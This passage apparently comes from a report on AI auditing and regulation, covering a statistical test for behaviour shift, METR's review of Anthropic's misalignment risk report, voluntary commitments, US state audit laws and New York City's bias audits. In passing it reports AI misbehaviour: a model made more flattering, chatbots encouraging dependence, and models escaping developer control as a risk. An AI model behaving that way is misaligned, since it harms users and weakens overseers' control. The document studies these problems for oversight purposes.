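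Facchini recommends auditing a developer's successive models as a group, recording which version produced every answer, and repeating an audit whenever the model changes instead of on a fixed date. The second recommendation would take developers little effort and would help most, because the third depends on knowing when the model has changed. Recording versions would not reveal every change, however. Between September and October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 although the version name in its answers stayed the same. With only two runs, Facchini could not tell whether the model had changed or its answers had simply varied.

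### A statistical test for changed behaviour

An auditor could look for unannounced changes by asking a model the same questions every day, but an ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will probably raise one eventually if the auditor runs it often enough. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that an auditor can check after every answer without this problem.

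The test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed:

1. The auditor starts with an imaginary €1.
2. The original model and the current one answer the same prompt.
3. A scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity.
4. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, bets on how the two models' scores will differ.
5. The auditor's money grows if the bet was good and shrinks if it was bad.
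6. If the money ever reaches €20, the auditor concludes that the behaviour has changed.

If *b* is the score of the original model's answer, *b*′ the score of the current model's answer, and φ the function that the network has learned, each prompt changes the money as follows:

new amount = old amount × [1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)] ÷ e^ε

The tolerance ε is how much change the auditor will accept. When ε is zero, the test is meant to detect any change. A larger ε lowers the return on every bet, so a small change in behaviour no longer produces a profit.

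If the model has not changed, the bets are fair at best, so the auditor cannot expect to end up with more than the original €1. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching €20 to one in 20, however long the betting continues. If the model has changed, the network learns to predict the difference and the money tends to grow. At an average gain of 1% per prompt, reaching €20 would take about 300 prompts, and at 3% about 100.

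Richter and colleagues tried the test on three small models that anyone can download. They retrained copies of each to remove its safety training, then checked whether the test detected the change. It did so almost 80% of the time even for the copies that had changed least, often within a few hundred prompts. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

The method is practical for outsiders because it needs only access to the programming interface. If an auditor had scored each Copilot answer 1 when the filter blocked the question and 0 when it did not, a few dozen prompts would probably have been enough to detect the fall in the share of English questions blocked, from 90% to 30%.

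But the test detects changes only in the behaviour the auditor chose to score. A test for toxicity would miss a new preference for elite founders. Nor does the test show why the behaviour changed or whether the change is for the better. It also needs the original model for comparison, which may no longer exist, so auditors would have to save a large set of its answers during the first audit, along with the exact prompts. They would also need a scoring program that stays the same, unlike Perspective API, which Richter and colleagues used to score toxicity.

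### A review with access to non-public evidence

All of these audits relied on what a customer or member of the public could see. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had more information when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. In the report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low as of July 2026. METR (2026) published its conclusions on 20 October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

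METR thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training to make the models behave as intended. But METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind the assessment would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

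Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to believe that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than outsiders would have concluded. A reviewer who had read only the public version could have reached the same overall verdict but trusted the safeguards too much.

METR's reason for agreeing also limits how long its agreement can last. An argument that a model is safe mainly because it lacks certain abilities weakens with each more capable successor, even if the safeguards stay the same. Anthropic had already released newer models by the time the review appeared.

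## Voluntary commitments, laws and what compliance has looked like

METR could read Anthropic's unpublished examples because the company agreed to show them. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to undergo an outside audit every year.

When a developer voluntarily promises to test its chatbot for dangerous advice before every release, it decides what counts as dangerous and how much testing is enough. If it skips the test to meet a launch date, outsiders may never find out, and those who do can usually only complain. American regulators can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but only if the promise was specific enough to show that the developer broke it. If a law requires the test, legislators or a regulator set the standard, officials can demand the records, and a breach can lead to a fine or a lawsuit.

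Many rules fall between voluntary commitments and binding law. California's SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety plan but requires it to publish and follow that plan. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with a binding law.

### Sixteen companies and their promises of 2023

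In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models in search of flaws, protect unreleased weights from theft, and report what their models could and could not do. The White House set up no system for checking whether they kept these promises.

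In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

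| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The companies' average score was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Adobe's score may be a misprint, because the averages in the study imply a score of about 50%. Apple's score is not comparable with the others because it had only five months between signing and the cut-off date.

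All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk the commitment listed. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. Half the companies scored zero on paying outsiders to report flaws, even though a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

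The scores do not measure how many commitments the companies kept. A company might guard its model weights well and say nothing about it, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some points were also easy to earn. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but half the companies had nothing to label because they made no models that generate either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

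The study also does not show that the commitments changed how companies behaved, because nobody had scored the companies before July 2023. The first seven to sign averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments suited the way it already worked. They recommend that future commitments state exactly what counts as success, fit the kind of company that signs them, and require a public progress report, for example after six months.

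### The accord of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a new set of voluntary commitments with President Trump in September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

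The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some in early December, after its AI task force met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026: form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
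- By 31 January 2027: have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" hold a meeting at which an independent committee of the board reviews compliance.

These promises are easier to check than those of 2023 because each company has promised to have an auditor by 1 January. But they are still voluntary, and they set no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive no report in 2027 and still have kept its promise. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that has made auditors more lenient in other industries.

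The White House is considering whether to turn the voluntary accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### What the laws require

The table covers the main laws that apply to language model developers or to companion chatbots, along with the EU code. The American laws identify "frontier" models mainly by the computing power used in training.

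| Law or code | Documentation | Moderation | Audit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on the model; public summary of training data | No particular filter, but developers of the most capable models must reduce serious risks | Developers must test the most capable models; the European Commission can run its own evaluations | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
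| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A standard form; a safety framework and reports for the most capable models | Safeguards against serious risks | Outside evaluators for the most capable models, with exceptions | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Public safety framework; transparency reports; reports of serious incidents to the state | No particular filter | None required | 1 January 2026 |
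| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53 | No particular filter | Independent audit every year | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 1119 | Child-safety risk assessment | Limits on what companion chatbots say to children, and protective default settings | Independent audit of compliance | 1 July 2027 |

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, passed a year after the governor vetoed a stricter version. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Developers must state in their transparency reports to what extent they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any.

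Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026, after New York had adopted a similar law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law takes most of its definitions and thresholds from the other two states' laws, so developers do not have to write three different sets of documents. Its main addition is an audit requirement, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from disclosure to verification, because the earlier laws relied mostly on what developers said about themselves.

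According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is at most 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

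The yearly audit checks whether a developer complies with the law, including whether it follows the safety framework it wrote. To confirm that, an auditor would need the kind of access that Brundage and colleagues describe for their second AI Assurance Level.

### Catastrophes and everyday harms

SB 53 and SB 315 target catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

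Few of the documented harms in public collections come close to meeting SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes the Air Canada chatbot's wrong advice about fares and ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man was a murderer. It would also exclude suicides that each followed a separate conversation, however many there were, because no single incident would reach 50 deaths. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 while its chatbot kept causing most of the harms that people report.

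There is a reasonable case for starting with catastrophes, because consumer law, discrimination law and the courts already deal with many everyday harms, though slowly, whereas no lawsuit could make up for a successful biological attack. But a favourable audit in Illinois does not show that a chatbot gives good medical advice or treats dialects equally.

California's SB 1119 covers companion chatbots. The state named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. It can also cover a general-purpose assistant that sustains a relationship over many conversations, but it exempts customer service bots. A 2025 law had already required companion chatbots to disclose that they were AI and to have a procedure for users at risk of suicide.

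The new law regulates product design in much more detail, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*. For children, push notifications and long-term memory are off by default. A session generally lasts no more than an hour, and a child can chat for no more than two hours a day. Companies must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be sentient, flattering excessively or encouraging the child to depend on it.

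These are close to the features that the Raines and other families blame. If dependence on the chatbot is the underlying problem, limiting memory and time addresses it more directly than a better classifier for suicidal messages would. Brinsa, a consultant, adds that no list of banned phrases could satisfy the rules on dependence, because dependence builds up gradually.

The protections have gaps. They depend on recognising which users are children, mostly from age signals sent by the phone's operating system or app store. Memory can also stay on for 16- and 17-year-olds if the company has controls to keep it from making risky conversations worse. This exception might have covered Adam Raine, who was 16.

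A company must assess the risks to children before it launches a companion chatbot or substantially changes one. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* describes this as an annual duty, but Brinsa says the final text dropped the yearly schedule. If so, the rule suits products that change often, since a company that updates its chatbot three times in a year may need three assessments. Companies will probably argue about what counts as a substantial change. An update like the one that made GPT-4o more flattering might seem minor to its developer until people start using it.

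GovBuddy also reports that the audits will be confidential and that the attorney general will publish a report on them every year from 2028. Confidentiality may make companies more open with auditors, but parents comparing two chatbots may not be able to find out which did worse. Children and their parents can also sue. A California State Senate press release, issued before the governor signed the bill, said that families could do so over failures in crisis referral, parental notice and default protections, and over breaches of the rules on harmful answers. The prospect of many such suits may matter more to a large company than a regulator's fine.

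The EU's AI Act requires basic documentation for general-purpose models, adds duties for models that could cause large-scale damage, and sets separate rules for risky uses such as hiring.

### Deciding who may audit

The quality of an annual audit depends on the auditor, and until 2026 any American company could call itself an AI auditor. In September California's governor signed two laws to change this, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for "independent verification organisations", while AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit.

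CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office described the laws as the country's first standards for independent AI audits. That description is somewhat premature, because the working groups still have to write the standards. Until they do, the register can identify auditors without showing whether they are competent.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a state commission to study how to license auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports these measures, hopes the state's proximity to Washington will attract new auditing firms.

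Another California bill, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), would place auditors permanently inside AI companies. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that it would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, which matters because a company can use a risky model internally for months before releasing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill, subject to technical corrections, and thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. The legislature begins its main work in January, so the text may change a great deal.

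Congress could also overrule the states. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, that would for three years block state and local laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. Members of both parties support the draft but have not formally introduced it. If it passed early in 2027 as written, the block could still be in force when Illinois's audits begin.

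### New York City's compulsory bias audits

It is too early to judge the Illinois audits, but New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers programs that score or select job applicants, and most of these programs are not chatbots. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

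The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a program selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the software.

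Five months after the law took effect, 155 students posed as job seekers for the study *Null Compliance* (2024) and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The rules cover a program only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use the same biased program, and only one might owe an audit. An employer that tells its recruiters to give the score the same weight as other factors can decide for itself that the law does not apply. Outsiders cannot challenge that decision because they cannot see how the employer uses the score. The study calls the result "null compliance", because researchers could count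 the employers that complied but not those that broke the law.

An employer with a bad result also had reason to hide it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and the study put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. This may be why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. If the published audits come mainly from employers with good results, their average would be a poor measure of hiring software in general.

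Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, published in 44 reports, which covered only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The city kept no central collection. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which made it hard to tell whether a program had improved.

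Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can hide a problem. In an invented example, a program selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. It also selects 20 of another 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If 150 of those 200 are women, and the program selects men and women among them at the same rate, the true ratio is about 0.78. Gerchick and colleagues found that, allowing for missing data, many of the audited programs could fall below 0.8.

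Part of the trouble was that the rules were vague. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent the software, so they often could not give an auditor access to its inner workings or training data. A bank that builds a helpdesk on a rented language model would have the same problem.

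The city did little to enforce the law. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's record up to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the responsible department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

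Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some employers to stop using the software altogether, even though the city had not yet taken action against anyone. This helped applicants only if the people who replaced the software were less biased, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

Illinois's audit law avoids some of these weaknesses. It decides which developers need an audit by their revenue and the computing power they used, which outsiders can at least estimate, rather than by how developers describe their own decisions. It also covers only a handful of large companies, so a missing audit would be obvious. But the state will still need staff who can tell a good audit from a bad one, and New York City's department did not even use the expertise available elsewhere in city government.

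### The case for compulsory audits

Under a voluntary system, the companies with the most to hide can decline to take part. Most of the companies that the Foundation Model Transparency Index contacted in 2025 declined to submit answers, and no one could make them. A law also applies to companies that would not volunteer, provided that it does not let them decide whether they are covered.

A mandate can also protect a careful developer from its competitors. If one company delays a launch by two months so that auditors can finish, it may lose customers to a rival that skips the audit. A law that requires both to wait for an audit removes the rival's advantage.

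Supporters of mandatory audits also expect the mandates to increase the supply of auditors, because firms will not train many specialists for work that clients can cancel at will. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which have a steady income because the law requires large companies to have their books checked. It also argues that accountants have a reputation to protect, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts. But Arthur Andersen approved those accounts despite the risk to its reputation, so the case also shows that this incentive can fail.

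### The case against compulsory audits now

Critics can argue that a mandate today would make companies pass tests that nobody yet knows how to design. CDT, a non-profit, does not oppose such assessments, but its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes building evaluations that measure what assessors intend as still "notoriously difficult". Experts also disagree about which risks matter most. A law that required today's tests could have companies spending money on them long after they had stopped being suitable for newer models.

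SB 315 partly avoids this problem by having auditors check whether each company complies with its own framework, which the company updates every year, so legislators do not have to choose the tests. But a company with a weak framework can pass easily. Another company might promise more, miss one of its targets and fail, even though its models are safer. Over time, this could lead developers to promise less.

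A shortage of qualified auditors is another reason to wait. Few people understand both frontier models and auditing, and many of them have worked, or hope to work, for the companies they would examine. California's ban on unregistered auditors could shrink the supply further at first, though it should also keep out some firms that would approve anything. The shortage is a stronger argument against auditing every business that uses a chatbot than against the Illinois law, which covers few companies and gives them until 2028 to comply.

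Critics also warn of box-ticking, and New York City's experience supports them. Employers could satisfy Local Law 144 by posting a table of ratios, some based on incomplete data, without changing the software. The people who wrote the rules chose not to set a minimum ratio, require repairs or collect the reports in one place, but a law could do all three.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that governments may entrench rules that do not work if they regulate too early, but that serious harm may come first if they wait for better evidence. They propose a middle course. Because companies have much of the technical knowledge, the law should let them design their own safety practices but require them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies should have the power to check what the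 companies say. The disclosures and incident reports would help legislators write better rules later.

The argument about the order of events is persuasive, since a state that has never seen a company's safety evidence is unlikely to write good standards for it. But the argument depends on whether anyone checks that evidence. SB 53 requires no outside audit, so California must rely largely on reports the companies write themselves and on employees willing to speak up. Singer and colleagues accept that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. The report discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, both companies that these laws regulate.

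California has yet to make several decisions, including how detailed a company's safety framework has to be. The detail matters because an auditor can check a promise to test whether each new model helps with biological weapons and to delay its release if it scores above a stated threshold, but can check almost nothing in a promise to "take appropriate measures".
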